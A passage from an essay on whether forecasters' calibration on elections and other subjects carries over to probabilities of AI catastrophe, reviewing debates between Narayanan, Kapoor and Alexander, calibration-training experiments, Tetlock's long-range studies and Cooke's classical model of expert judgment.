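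Whether the same process produced the credence about AI depends on how broadly we describe the process. Suppose Felix forecasts elections by starting from polls and past results, then adjusting for news. For AI he has no polls or past results, so he weighs arguments about how AI systems might behave. If we describe his process as "start from the frequency in similar cases and adjust", he hardly used it for AI. If we describe it as "think hard and write down a number", he used it both times. But a process this broad could easily work for elections and fail for AI, so his success with elections is weak evidence that it works for AI. This is the generality problem again, and the argument fails if it describes the process broadly in one premise and narrowly in another.

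A computer program can apply the same process to every question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of language models for estimating confidence in claims about AI safety. The researchers first tested it on 100 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, all about events after the model's training data ended. Because the same program handles both kinds of question, the main doubt is whether its performance on public events carries over to claims about safety. A good score on the Metaculus questions is still little evidence that its estimates about safety are calibrated.

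### The dispute over aliens and impeachments

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject the premise about transfer. They imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. They wouldn't change their minds, because they don't expect skill at forecasting elections to generalize to something so different. They think human extinction from AI is also too different from anything forecasters have been tested on.

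The example is less damaging than it looks. We start out nearly certain that aliens won't land, so our credence that they will could rise by a large factor and still be tiny. If it began at one in a billion and the announcement multiplied the odds by 1,000, it would still be one in a million. The forecaster also has no evidence, whereas people who expect an AI catastrophe offer arguments that others can examine.

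Alexander starts from a case where forecasting works. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might estimate a 17 percent chance that a president will be impeached. Events to which they assign 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time. Other good forecasters would reach a similar number, and it would rise and fall with the news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. Alexander thinks we should call a number with these properties the chance of the event. He then asks readers to treat in exactly the same way his estimates of a 66 percent chance of a landing on Mars before 2050 and a 20 percent chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

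Forecasts of AI catastrophe lack most of these properties. Nobody can check how often such catastrophes happen when forecasters say 20 percent, and careful forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasters who start at 20 percent can still revise their estimates in response to news, but so can those who start at 0.1 percent.

Later in the essay Alexander concedes part of this, saying that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment, but that a number is still the clearest way to express such an opinion. He also denies that a probability should show how much its author knows. He says people should give heads 50 percent whether they know a coin is fair or suspect it is biased but don't know which way. This is a good defense of stating numbers, but it doesn't support the transfer argument. Felix's 10 percent for an election and his 10 percent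 for AI look the same, so a listener has to find out separately how much evidence he has for each.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to governments relying on those probabilities, because a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to explain why, and a forecaster's good record isn't an explanation. Alexander compares a well-informed scientist's 20 percent estimate to the statement that climatologists believe in global warming. From either, we can infer that arguments exist and have convinced someone who knows the field. The comparison would be stronger if AI researchers agreed with one another as much as climatologists do.

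Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they called catastrophic misalignment, unlike nuclear war, a "speculative" risk because research might yet show that the risk is zero. Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. Alexander and his colleagues accept that AI is harder to forecast but treat this as a difference of degree. That seems right, although the disagreement could also be a reason to trust forecasts of nuclear war less.

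Doubts about the numbers don't settle what governments should do. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson points out that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He recommends choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but that is also a judgment about an unprecedented event, and no forecasting record supports it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that precaution can be warranted, but ask for a stronger justification when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm.

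### Bias that varies between subjects

A change of subject adds uncertainty to Felix's forecast without making it worthless. A simple model measures this uncertainty in log-odds, where a probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). Felix's 10 percent has log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. Suppose that in each subject the right log-odds differ from his by a fixed amount, and that these amounts average zero across subjects with a standard deviation of 1. The value 1 is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate from data.

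One standard deviation below and above Felix's number, the log-odds are −3.20 and −1.20, which correspond to probabilities of about 4 and 23 percent. Other assumed values give these ranges:

| Standard deviation between subjects | Range for a stated 10% | Range for a stated 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 to 12% | 0.8 to 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 6 to 15% | 0.6 to 1.6% |
| 1 | 4 to 23% | 0.4 to 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 45% | 0.1 to 7% |

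A longer record on elections would measure Felix's bias about elections more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the range for AI, which comes from how much his bias about AI might differ. Testing him on more subjects helps a little, because it shows whether his biases average zero. With long records on five subjects, the standard deviation for a new subject is √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.1, and it falls towards 1 as the number of subjects grows.

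A combined record can hide differences in calibration between subjects. Suppose that when Felix says 10 percent, the event happens 4 percent of the time in half of his subjects and 16 percent of the time in the other half. With equal numbers of forecasts in each half, his 10 percent forecasts look perfectly calibrated. To judge how far to trust him on a new subject, a listener should check how much his calibration varies across the subjects he has already forecast. This check could still lead the listener to trust him too much on AI, which may differ more from elections than elections differ from wars.

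How much the range matters depends on the decision. If a precaution costs 2 percent of the damage from a catastrophe, a government should take it at any probability between 4 and 23 percent. If it costs 10 percent, Felix's forecast doesn't determine whether to take it, because 10 percent falls within his range.

### Very low probabilities

Small probabilities need long records even when the subject stays the same. Suppose the true rate of some kind of disaster is 1 percent, and we want to know whether the record favors 1 percent over 0.1 percent. On average, each question changes the logarithm of the odds between the two rates by

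0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

Suppose the higher of two candidate rates is the true one. For the expected evidence to favor 1 percent over 0.1 percent by 20 to 1, the expected log likelihood ratio, summed over independent questions, must reach ln 20, or about 3. This takes about 210 questions. By the same standard, distinguishing 10 percent from 1 percent takes only about 21, while distinguishing 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent takes about 2,100.

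Luck can still mislead us after 210 questions. If the true rate is 1 percent, there is about a 12 percent chance that none of the disasters happens, and the record would then favor the wrong rate by nearly 7 to 1. The evidence for 1 percent reaches 20 to 1 only if at least three disasters happen, which has a probability of about 35 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record almost never reveals that the forecaster exaggerates small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G states 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each must make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the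 same chance of getting the better Brier score.

These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck swamps the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1 percent of questions with a true probability below 1 percent. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is then about ε²/4 per question, and its variance is also about ε²/4. F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead when the average advantage is about 1.645 standard errors, which takes

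1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 110,000 questions

The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000 questions. If every question came from the range where F and G disagree, about 1,000 would be enough.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to 300 independent dangers that each have a true probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and the record will favor one in a million over 1 percent by about 20 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that such exaggeration is undetectable in principle. Their practical objection is much stronger. A forecaster is unlikely to have a record on 300 such independent dangers, and such a record would still have to transfer to AI.

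They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it infinitely penalizes a mistaken credence of 0. Someone who thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505 percent. Although this is about 50 times the lower number, it is the probability that this person should use when deciding what to do, so it isn't an exaggeration.

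### Long horizons and missing feedback

Most forecasting records consist of questions that resolve within months or a few years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will reach a given test score next year, but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general. The second question is both vaguer and more distant.

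Small yearly errors also add up. If the risk of catastrophe were the same every year from 2027 to 2100, a total of 10 percent would mean about 0.14 percent a year, and a total of 20 percent about 0.30 percent a year. Telling those rates apart would take thousands of one-year forecasts. The risk from AI presumably isn't constant either, so Felix also has to judge how it will change, and one-year questions don't test that.

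Feedback can give a forecaster a good record that is weaker evidence about questions where feedback isn't available. Suppose Felix at first gave a 10 percent chance to events that happened only 3 percent of the time, and he learned to say 3 percent whenever he felt like saying 10. His later record on those questions is excellent, but he can't correct his forecast of AI catastrophe in the same way. His first forecasts on each new subject, before he had seen any results, would be better evidence of how reliable his AI forecast is than his later ones.

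Groups of forecasters also need feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a few elections would expose a bias towards incumbents among election forecasters, but a similar bias about AI could last much longer. They suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, which would raise the group's average estimate. They also mention reasons to expect underestimates, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That may be a reasonable rule for policy, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

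Some researchers use other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcomes. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn rewards for predicting what other forecasters will say. On questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work as well for AI, where forecasters have little evidence to find and can just predict the last published median. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the median was right.

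### Arguments in place of base rates

Data on many small events can sometimes support a probability for a large one that has never occurred. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. Scientists use data from nuclear tests and some physical assumptions to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because scientists can model how the small impacts relate to the large ones. Nobody has a comparable model relating elections to AI catastrophes.

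When there are few precedents, forecasters have to rely more on arguments. Alexander begins with a low probability because most technologies don't destroy the world, then raises it because AI seems more dangerous than most. The answer depends heavily on how much he raises it. Raising it from 0.01 to 10 percent multiplies the odds by about 1,100, while raising an election forecast from 30 to 50 percent multiplies them by only 2.3. A good record on elections is therefore little evidence that someone can judge an adjustment as large as the one for AI.

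Tokson thinks the separate steps of a catastrophe have precedents. AI already exceeds human ability in some fields, existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goals, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. He proposes estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the estimates. For example, steps with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, each conditional on the ones before it, give 9.6 percent. But if each estimate is 1.5 times the correct value, the correct answer is only 2.8 percent.

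Splitting the question still helps, because the step about AI capabilities may resolve earlier and show whose judgment is better. A record on that step wouldn't have to transfer to the whole question. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the question into four steps, but in 2025 it reported no known expert estimates for them.

Being good at forecasting elections also doesn't settle when arguments should outweigh base rates, so two people with equally good records can disagree about it. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) gives superintelligence at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years, because nobody can be confident that it won't. A critic replied that it has only a very small chance of arriving in any single decade.

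Relying on base rates can be a mistake too. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a March 3, 2020 column in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of Covid-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread, while "base-raters" doubted that the very bad scenarios would happen. Cowen noted that research on superforecasters often favored base-rate thinking, but this time the growthers were right. The AI Futures Project chose this example with hindsight, and acknowledges that other scares, perhaps including the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Still, someone who built a good record in quieter years by expecting little to change could have badly underestimated the pandemic.

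### What a good record can still show

A record across many subjects can show that Felix isn't generally overconfident. Suppose people also differ in a general bias that affects all their forecasts, and that this too has a standard deviation of 1, again only for illustration. If the two kinds of bias are independent, their combined standard deviation is √2, and a stranger's 10 percent corresponds to roughly 3 to 31 percent. A listener could learn Felix's general bias from a long record across many subjects and correct for it, which would narrow the range to 4 to 23 percent. This improvement is useful but much smaller than an almost perfect reliability diagram might suggest.

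Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on a limited form of this inference. They say that if any estimates of AI risk deserve weight, forecasting specialists' estimates deserve more than AI experts', because past research on other questions found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious, and see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group on the arrival of human-level AI.

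A forecaster's record is better evidence when its questions are more similar to the one at issue. Suppose Felix has also given 10 percent to 30 other feared catastrophes, and none of them happened. If they were independent and 10 percent was right each time, the chance of none happening would be about 4 percent. The record would suggest that he exaggerates dangers, even if his election forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

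Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of future success with them. But people can agree about milestones while disagreeing about catastrophe. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor list predictions they share. The idea came from a two-day workshop where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none, although their long-run expectations differ greatly. If both groups give an outcome the same probability, then whether it happens is not evidence for one group over the other.

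Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework of AI as a normal technology holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will be a fairly normal technology until it can do nearly everything that people can. Accurate forecasts before that point would therefore be weak evidence about what happens afterwards. The groups behind the two views have been working together on measurements that could show earlier which view is right.

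## Experiments on whether calibration carries over

Felix's forecast of an AI catastrophe differs from his election forecasts in subject, difficulty and time horizon. Other forecasters give such a catastrophe much lower probabilities than election forecasts usually involve. Researchers have tested whether people stay calibrated when each of these factors changes, though often with small samples.

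### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from experiments and routine forecasts in the United States that weather forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures.

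The temperature results are a small test of whether calibration carries over. Official temperature forecasts at the time gave a number or a range with no probability attached. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* compares experiments in which forecasters also stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside their range. Their calibration therefore extended to a kind of forecast they didn't normally make. But they were still forecasting the weather, and they could soon check the result.

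Quick feedback seems to matter for calibration. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) name racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as other well-calibrated groups. All these groups learn promptly whether they were right. Doctors making diagnoses and executives predicting the market are often overconfident.

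### Training on one task and testing on another

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, had the same pattern.

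Such fast improvement suggests that people mainly learned a simple correction, such as lowering all their numbers. This correction works on new questions only if they make the same mistake there.

In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration training in one subject carries over to another. They asked 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school to answer questions with ranges they were 80 percent sure contained the right answer. The general-knowledge questions included how many countries the Nile crosses. After a first test, 27 participants received a document explaining how overconfident they had been. Everyone then took another general-knowledge test and one on petroleum engineering.

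Before training, the trained group's ranges contained the truth 42 percent of the time. After training, they did so 59 percent of the time on general knowledge and 50 percent on petroleum engineering. The untrained group did just as well on the petroleum questions, which suggests that none of the improvement carried over, although comparing the trained group only with its own starting point would suggest that about half did.

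The experiment can't distinguish partial transfer from none, because the trained and untrained groups differed in more than the training. In the untrained group, 72 percent had already learned about calibration elsewhere, compared with 40 percent of the trained group. The researchers also moved two people who failed a quiz on the training material into the untrained group. Both problems weaken the comparison between the groups, which would normally be more convincing because it allows for differences between the tests.

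Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The course used general-knowledge questions, while the tests were about city populations. In one task, analysts judged statements true or false and gave their confidence. In the other, they gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population.

Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. The course made them less confident on both tasks, which improved their calibration on the ranges but worsened their underconfidence on the statements. Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure is so small because opposite errors almost cancelled out. The averages for each task imply that after the course the analysts were still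 overconfident by at least 14 points on the ranges and underconfident by at least 12 on the statements.

Analysts' improvement on one task was practically unrelated to their improvement on the other, with a correlation of −0.06. If the course had taught them to judge their own knowledge better, those who improved most on one task should also have tended to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. They had no untrained group for comparison, but practice alone seems unlikely to explain opposite effects on the two tasks.

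Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report a more encouraging result for forecasts of real events in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They ran a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly improved the students' calibration and accuracy. This suggests that people can apply what they learn in an exercise to real forecasts, at least when the outcomes are known within weeks.

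### Harder questions

People are usually more overconfident on harder sets of questions, and often underconfident on very easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. For example, people might average 70 percent confidence on a set where they get 60 percent right, and 85 percent confidence on a set where they get 90 percent right. Good calibration on questions of medium difficulty would therefore be weak evidence of good calibration on harder ones.

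Part of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. Researchers measure overconfidence by subtracting the share of right answers from average confidence, so a lower share raises measured overconfidence. Suppose someone has a 75 percent chance of being right on each question and always says 75 percent. By luck, she gets 13 of 20 right on one quiz and 17 of 20 on another. If a researcher uses these scores to label the first quiz hard and the second easy, the test-taker will seem overconfident by 10 percentage points on the hard quiz and underconfident by 10 on the easy one.

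The ends of the scale also contribute. On true-or-false questions, people state a confidence between 50 and 100 percent, so someone who is only guessing can't be underconfident, and someone who is always right can't be overconfident. Random variation in the numbers people choose has a similar effect, because it weakens the relation between their confidence and how often they are right.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact conditions for the effect. Let p be the share of right answers in each set of questions and c the average confidence. Overconfidence is c − p, and the effect appears when it tends to fall as p rises:

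Cov(p, c − p) = Cov(p, c) − Var(p) < 0

A judge avoids the effect only if their average confidence rises by at least one point for every point that their share of right answers rises. Even someone who knew exactly how hard every set of questions was would usually show the effect, because luck adds to the variance of the share of right answers but not to its covariance with average confidence. Merkle concludes that judges of all types show the effect in almost all cases.

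Experimenters can also create overconfidence by choosing too many trick questions, such as whether Rome is further north than New York (it is). Harvey (1997) reports that some overconfidence remains when the questions are more representative, so the problem of difficulty is probably real, but smaller than it appears in the raw results.

It isn't obvious how to correct Felix's 10 percent for this. On true-or-false questions, an overconfident person's credences are too far from 50 percent, which would make 10 percent too low. But if Felix started from a very low base rate and trusted his arguments too much, 10 percent would be too high.

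### Experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* project collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events up to five years ahead. Tetlock published the main results in 2005, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) summarize them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In their own fields, experts struggled to forecast better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Accuracy declined with the time horizon, but the rate of decline depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

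In a later tournament, several research groups collected forecasts on the same questions. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, the questions covered several subjects and were about outcomes a few weeks to several months away. One group, the Good Judgment Project, called its most accurate participants superforecasters.

The superforecasters' advantage persisted after they were selected, though it should have disappeared if they had only been lucky. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock's figures: ordinary teams beat the combined forecast of the crowd by about 10 percent, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 percent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 percent. AI Impacts infers that these percentages refer to Brier scores. On that reading, if the crowd scored 0.20, the ordinary teams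 would have scored 0.18, the markets 0.144, and the superforecasters between about 0.10 and 0.12.

Some of this advantage may have come from working with other excellent forecasters. But Atanasov (2023) reports later research suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how researchers elicit or combine their forecasts. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2017 finding by Moore and colleagues that training with feedback was also associated with better calibration, mainly because people became less overconfident.

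The tournament is good evidence that skill carries over between political questions with short horizons. Evidence about other tasks is more limited. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory tests of consistency, discrimination and coherence. The superforecasters matched or outperformed less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. This suggests a general ability, but coherent credences can still be badly calibrated.

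*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found few studies that compare skilled generalists with specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. The review also corrects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent. That figure comes from a comparison that used the project's best method of combining forecasts, so it doesn't measure the skill of individual superforecasters.

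### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Few people have scored forecasts that look decades ahead, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to judge, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Tetlock did ask a few precise long-range questions. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also forecast whether 40 borders or territories would change.

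Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022. They counted anyone who had worked or written on the topic as an expert. The base-rate column in this table gives the score of someone who always stated the frequency that researchers later observed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Brier score | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
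| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone scored worse at longer horizons, partly because more changes happened in 25 years than in 5, which made the outcomes harder to predict. Comparing forecasters with the base rate allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the experts did no better than the base rate at 5 years but beat it by half at 25. On borders, experts and non-experts both beat the base rate by a third at 5 years and by only about an eighth at 25.

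Calibration varied much less than discrimination. The calibration score was 0.002 or 0.003 for both groups on both subjects, so credences typically missed the frequencies by about 5 percentage points. But over 25 years, nuclear experts gave an average of 72 percent to the declarations that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, experts gave 37 and 14 percent, slightly worse than non-experts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that the nuclear experts' 25-year forecasts had an AUC of 0.97, higher than the 0.86 for border forecasts only five years ahead.

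This is fairly good news for the transfer of calibration, although the average forecasts were about 2 percentage points above the base rate on nuclear weapons and 2 points below it on borders. In log-odds, these biases were roughly 0.25 and −0.17, which is much less variation than the standard deviation of 1 assumed earlier for Felix would imply. A standard deviation of 0.25 would fit better, and would give a range of only 8 to 12 percent around his forecast. But nuclear weapons and borders are both familiar topics in international politics, and AI could differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

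The evidence also rests on few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, so the nuclear scores depend heavily on whether people recognized those three countries as likely candidates. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they say the questions were easy and the period was calm. The forecasters also had only about a minute per country, so they might have done better with more time. The experts' advantage remained when the researchers checked for near misses by scoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons.

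The study also shows how errors can grow with the forecast horizon. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most people who gave an event at least 10 percent for the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. Unless the risk declined over time, their 25-year forecasts could be too low even if their five-year forecasts were calibrated.

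People in the 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. On average, proliferation experts said 5 percent for the next 10 years and 40 percent for the next 100, which is consistent with a constant risk per decade. Non-experts said 13 and 42 percent, but a constant risk of 13 percent per decade would reach 75 percent in a century. Although the two groups had very different views of the first decade, they nearly agreed about the century, so knowing which group had the better record would hardly change a listener's estimate for the century.

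### Cooke's classical model

People who need an expert's answer to a question that nobody can check sometimes test the expert on related questions first. Roger Cooke's classical model is a formal version of this practice. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) mention its use during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat and in decisions about public health, aviation safety and earthquake resistance. The method has six steps:

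1. Researchers choose seed questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the researchers know them or will learn them later.
2. For each unknown quantity, every expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5 percent of the time, for example.
3. Researchers test whether the true values fall between each expert's percentiles as often as they should.
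4. They also measure how informative the expert's answers are. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. They multiply the two results to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off.
6. They use these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that nobody can check.

Cooke calls the result of the calibration test "statistical accuracy". It is a p-value: the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the true values at least as badly by chance. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the observed ones. For n questions, researchers calculate

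2n Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose three volcanologists answer ten seed questions.

| | True values in each interval | p-value | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Luis | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 67% |
| Petra | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

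Petra gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fall outside them, so the cut-off excludes her. Luis gets twice Marta's weight because he is more informative and nearly as well calibrated. Poor calibration is common in real panels. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

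### Whether good answers to seed questions carry over

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in the same 33 applications. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. On the questions used to set the weights, Cooke's weights had a better combined score for calibration and information in 32 of the 33. This isn't surprising, since researchers had chosen the weights to do well on those questions.

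A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and repeated the test for every possible division. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to hold out two. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 applications, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Their combined score was typically higher by a factor of 1.44, compared with 3.36 on the questions used to set the weights.

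This advantage came from more informative answers, not better calibration. On the held-out questions, the answers from Cooke's method were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75 percent as high. Good performance on some seed questions therefore helped to identify experts whose answers would be more useful on others.

The results also varied greatly between applications. Cooke's weights had more than seven times the combined score of equal weights in one application and less than half in another. The number of seed questions was practically unrelated to how well the method worked. The method worked best when the panel's best expert was well calibrated.

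Earlier tests had produced mixed results. Robert Clemen held out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that Cooke's weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replies that holding out one question is unfair to his method. Suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.8 while another always gives it 0.2. The experts did equally well, so they should get equal weight. But if we hold out one toss that landed tails, the remaining record favors the first expert by 4 to 1, and the weighted forecast for the held-out toss wrongly favors heads, at 0.68. Holding out a toss that landed heads causes the opposite mistake.

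This is a fair objection. Holding out two questions of ten has a milder version of the same problem, so the result of 26 out of 33 may understate the advantage of Cooke's weights. But Cooke helped run the test of his own method. Colson and Cooke also say that different researchers' programs give inconsistent results for the same data, and that only theirs has been checked in detail against the standard software.

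A more basic limitation is that the held-out questions are also seed questions, so researchers chose them from the same field and someone can find their answers. Researchers ask experts the target questions because existing data and models can't answer them. As Colson and Cooke acknowledge, researchers rarely get to observe the answers.

Suppose the volcanologists' seed questions concern the ash from past eruptions, and the target question is how much ash the largest eruption of the next century will produce. If every expert relies on the same mistaken theory of very large eruptions, they could still give excellent answers about ordinary ones, and no way of dividing the seed questions would reveal the mistake. The cross-validation supports the claim that calibration carries over between questions of the same kind, but the classical model also depends on calibration carrying over to a harder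 kind of question, often with a longer horizon.

### Very low probabilities

Most of these experiments also provide little evidence about probabilities near 0. In the classical model, experts usually give no percentile lower than the 5th. A panel could pass the test even if events it considered one-in-a-thousand happened one time in a hundred, because it never has to identify such events.

Tetlock's long-range study used a scale with steps of 10 percentage points. When people complained that it was too coarse for unlikely events, the researchers told them to round to 0 if the probability seemed closer to 0 than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of forecasts on nuclear status and borders were 0. Nora's 1 percent and a colleague's 4 percent would both have become 0, so the study can't show whether people can tell such probabilities apart.

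The rounding hardly affects Brier scores but can greatly change logarithmic ones. Tetlock and colleagues replaced each 0 with 1 percent to avoid infinite penalties. If an event happened, someone whose estimate of 4 percent had been rounded to 0 would therefore get a logarithmic score of 4.6 instead of 3.2. The comparison of experts with non-experts on the logarithmic score depends partly on the researchers' choice of 1 percent.

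The forecasts of nuclear war also show how much a single rare event can affect accuracy scores. No war occurred by 2022, so the proliferation experts, who had given it lower probabilities, had an average Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for non-experts. If a war had begun in the first ten years, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. The actual outcome doesn't show that the lower forecasts were right, because even a risk of 5 percent a year would have left a 28 percent chance of no nuclear war in 25 years.

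For future studies, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a continuous scale. One method is to ask people how likely an event is ever to happen and, if it does, by what dates it will be 25, 50 or 75 percent likely to have happened. Researchers can then calculate a small probability for any period without making people choose between 0 and 10 percent. Tetlock and colleagues also recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes underestimates of rare events more heavily. With these changes, researchers could record small probabilities more precisely, but they would still need hundreds of questions with known outcomes to test whether those probabilities are calibrated.

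## Short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts of AI catastrophe

Tetlock's long-range study found that people can forecast familiar political topics decades ahead with some skill, but it didn't cover AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, collected short-run forecasts and estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe from the same people, so researchers can compare their short-run accuracy with those estimates.

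### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

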